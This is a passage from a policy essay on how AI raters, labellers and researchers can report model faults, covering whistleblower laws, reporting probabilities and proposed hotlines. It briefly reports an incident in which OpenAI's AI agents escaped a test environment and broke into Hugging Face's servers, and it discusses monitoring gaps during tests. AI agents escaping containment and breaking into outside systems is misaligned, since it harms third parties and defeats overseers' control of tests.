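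Workers find it hard to challenge an account deactivation because the platform may give no reason. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to adopt rules requiring that a human make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account and that the platform explain it. These rules cover only work done in the EU, so they would not help a rater in Nairobi. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), California's No Robo Bosses Act, signed in September, bars employers from leaving dismissals to AI alone. The act may not help crowdworkers whom the platform treats as independent contractors.

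An outsourcer has reasons to keep a warning from its client, especially after Sama lost its Meta contract within two months of the smart-glasses story. Some AI companies set rules for their suppliers. In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, senators noted that OpenAI's supplier code requires non-retaliation policies and channels for whistleblowers. Such a code may protect workers from retaliation by the outsourcer, but it doesn't stop the client from ending the outsourcer's contract.

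Remote assistance is closer to aviation in some ways, because agents know whose cars they are helping and a dangerous mistake is easier to describe than a subtle change in a chatbot. The biggest difference from aviation is the penalty for admitting a mistake. Waymo could reduce that penalty by letting agents who report their own errors keep working while they retrain, unless the error was serious or repeated.

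### The chance that a warning works

Suppose a model begins to invent sources in its answers about tax law, and 50 raters are working on the project. Each has a 0.5 chance of seeing a clear example. A rater who sees one has a 0.4 chance of recognising the fault, and a rater who recognises it has a 0.3 chance of reporting it. The chance that a particular rater reports the fault is

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06

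If 50 raters each have an independent 6 per cent chance of reporting a fault, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.94^50, or about 95 per cent. If the company acts on half of the faults that raters report, the chance that a fault is both reported and acted on is about 48 per cent.

But raters aren't independent, because they follow the same instructions. In the extreme case, the instructions lead either all or none of them to recognise a given fault. The table shows what happens as raters have more in common, with each rater's chance of reporting still at 6 per cent.

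| What happens to all 50 raters together (illustrative) | At least one reports | The company acts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 48% |
| All or none can recognise the fault | 40% | 20% |
| All or none also see it | 20% | 10% |
| All or none are also willing to report | 6% | 3% |

Real projects probably fall between these rows, because raters see different answers but the same pay cut or wave of dismissals can frighten them all at once.

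The best remedy depends on what the raters share. In the second row, hiring another 50 raters or making each one twice as willing to report would make almost no difference. Better instructions that let raters recognise 80 per cent of such faults would raise the chance of a report from 40 to 80 per cent. An outside tester who had never read the instructions could also help.

People may also hold back because they assume someone else will act. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard over an intercom what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening. If five people each independently had a 31 per cent chance of acting, at least one would do so 84 per cent of the time, about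 the same as for a single person who thought no one else was listening.

A labeller who knows that hundreds of others have the same task could easily assume that someone else will report a problem. A company could ask particular labellers each week to look for anything strange, so that somebody feels responsible.

### Who the law protects

| Law | Status | Contractors | Outsourced workers abroad |
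|---|---|---|---|
| EU whistleblower directive | In force, and extended to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Covered, including suppliers' workers | Not excluded, but hard to enforce outside the EU |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Not covered | Not covered |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | Covered | Not mentioned, so probably not covered |
| Kenyan law | No general whistleblower law as of 2025 | Little protection | Outsourcers' local employees have some protection under employment law |
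| Philippine law | No general whistleblower law as of 2025 | Limited protection | Outsourcers' local employees have some protection for complaints about pay and workplace hazards |

The EU directive protects the widest range of people, including employees, self-employed people and anyone working under the direction of a contractor, subcontractor or supplier. Organisations with at least 50 workers must have a reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The directive also protects the firm a whistleblower works for, and counts early cancellation of a contract as a possible form of retaliation. An AI company could therefore be breaking the rules if it dropped an outsourcing firm because one of the firm's workers had reported a breach.

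But the directive protects only reports about breaches of certain EU laws, such as those on data protection and AI. A rater who reports that a chatbot has become slightly worse at medicine may not have found a breach of any law. A labeller in Nairobi would also struggle to use the directive against a Kenyan employer, because a Kenyan court would normally decide the case under Kenyan law.

SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, covers far fewer people. It protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An in-house red teamer might qualify, but someone doing the same work for an outsourcer would not. SB 53 does require large developers to offer an anonymous channel and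 update the reporter monthly, which is close to what aviation does.

SB 53 also limits its protection to safety disclosures about risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). A fault that could kill one child at a school bus would fall well below that threshold.

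The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would set a lower threshold. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of federal law or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. No contract could take away these rights. A worker who won a case would get the job back, damages, and twice the lost pay with interest. An American rater on $435 a week who lost ten weeks' work would be owed $8,700 for lost pay, plus interest.

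The bill has a gap for outsourced workers. It protects reports to regulators, law enforcement and Congress, and internal reports to a supervisor or someone else at the employer who can act. It defines the employer as whoever pays the worker, so it would cover a GlobalLogic rater who warned a GlobalLogic manager, but apparently not one who went directly to Google. The ban on retaliation might not apply to Google either, because Google would not be the rater's employer under this definition.

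The U.S. Senate bill doesn't mention workers abroad. American courts generally assume that a law applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise. In 2014 a federal appeals court used that principle to reject a whistleblower claim by Liu Meng-Lin, who had worked for Siemens in China. Waymo's agents in the Philippines would probably face the same problem.

Congress had made little progress on the bill by the autumn of 2026. Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists no action after the bill was referred to a committee in May 2025. In June 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues write that the amendment extends protection to contractors, but the original bill already covered them. By mid-October, the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's version had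 passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

Kenya's Employment Act makes it unfair to dismiss an employee for bringing a complaint against the employer, unless the complaint was irresponsible and baseless. A Sama annotator who complained about Meta would not obviously be protected, because Meta was Sama's client. Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in 2024 that former moderators could sue Meta in Kenya, but that did not create a general right to report. Philippine law gives workers a right to report workplace hazards, but a danger to children in Austin is not a hazard in the workplace of a remote agent in Manila who reports it.

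An older American law might be more useful to remote agents. Since 2015, the road safety regulator has been able to reward employees and contractors of vehicle manufacturers, parts suppliers and dealers if their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. In 2021 it awarded over $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer in South Korea, so workers abroad can qualify. It is less clear whether "contractor" includes someone employed by an outsourcing company. The proposed AI bill has no such rewards, as Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* points out.

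### OpenAI's dismissed researchers

Permanent staff can also lose their jobs in disputes over what they may share. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

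The researchers dispute this. Korbak was told the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR, a non-profit, to investigate a serious security incident in July, in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Korbak says that talking to METR was part of the job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

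OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking model designs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The company had recent reason to worry about secrecy, because police had arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, adds that the three deny ever giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI.

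The public facts fit either account. Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. It would help to know what the researchers shared, which rule they broke and whether OpenAI had dismissed other people for similar messages. Twenty House Democrats asked the company about several of these points on 29 October.

Neither SB 53 nor the proposed federal law would clearly have protected the three for talking to METR or Greenblatt, because an outside evaluator is not a regulator, a member of Congress or a manager at the company. This is a serious weakness if outside evaluators are supposed to check AI companies, because evaluators need staff to speak frankly, even about details a company might consider sensitive.

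Permanent researchers still have advantages that a rater lacks. They may know which executive to approach, they can understand what they see, and journalists listen to them. Some can also afford to take a financial risk. Sayidali and colleagues describe how Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after media coverage.

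Even so, a warning may fail after employees have recognised a problem and reported it to people who can act. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that models could ship on time, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the New York Times.

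OpenAI has since built new automated monitors, which it says flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the incident. If they work as well on new incidents, the company will depend less on staff to notice such faults, but somebody will still have to stop a test when an alert arrives.

### Better channels and their costs

In a 2024 letter, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for anonymous ways to report risks to company boards, regulators and an independent organisation. Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, attached the letter to testimony to the US Senate. Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

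An independent hotline for support workers could play the role that NASA plays in aviation. It would particularly help workers who don't know who the client is, because they could send the project's code name and task number, and the hotline could identify the company. The AI companies that signed a safety accord at the White House in September 2026 promised independent auditors and a committee to review the auditors' findings. That committee could also receive workers' reports, though the accord is voluntary. Companies could also agree to such a hotline in their contracts with outsourcers.

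Companies may object that outsiders would see trade secrets or users' private data. Workers could avoid much of this problem by reporting a task number instead of copying the material. An annotator who found intimate footage, for example, should not have to send it to another stranger. The hotline could ask the AI company to examine the item and explain what it did, and would have the right to inspect the original if the answer was unconvincing.

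Removing names won't always hide the reporter. If only three people rate answers in Malay, a comment about a mistranslated Malay insult must have come from one of them. The hotline could hold a report until it had several similar ones, but waiting would be dangerous if the fault could soon hurt someone. Workers should know before they report that they could be identified, and should be able to choose whether the hotline passes the report on.

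Paying raters for time to write up concerns would cost little. Giving 50 raters ten minutes each at $15 an hour would cost $125 a week. If each sent one comment and an engineer spent five minutes on it, the engineer would need about four hours to read them all. Most comments about rare faults would probably be false alarms, and the engineer's time is likely to cost more than the raters'. Paying for each report would probably add to the false alarms by rewarding people who send a lot of reports. A fixed weekly allowance avoids that, although some raters would take the ten minutes and write nothing useful.

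Feedback could be a short reply, such as "known fault, fixed on Tuesday" or "not a fault, because the law changed in March". The second reply would also teach the rater something and might reduce false alarms. A company may not want to describe every weakness to thousands of contractors, but it can usually confirm that someone looked into a report without giving details.

Unions could collect reports from workers at several outsourcers and notice when raters on different projects see the same fault. They could also present a concern without naming the person who raised it. In a related system on American railways, NASA receives reports of close calls, and representatives of workers, managers and the regulator review them together. Companies may suspect a union of using safety complaints to bargain over pay, and some complaints will involve both safety and pay, such as those about time limits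 too short for accurate checking. Joint review would help separate evidence of a fault from the wider dispute, but it would be harder to arrange on a crowdwork platform, where workers may have no recognised union and rarely meet.

None of these channels would protect workers if the AI company could respond by ending the outsourcer's whole contract. The AI company could guarantee the workers' wages for three months if it left soon after a serious report. For 1,000 people on $300 a month, that would cost $900,000, which a company the size of Meta could easily afford but a struggling outsourcer might not. A rule against leaving an outsourcer after a complaint would go too far, because a failing outsourcer could file complaints to keep its business.
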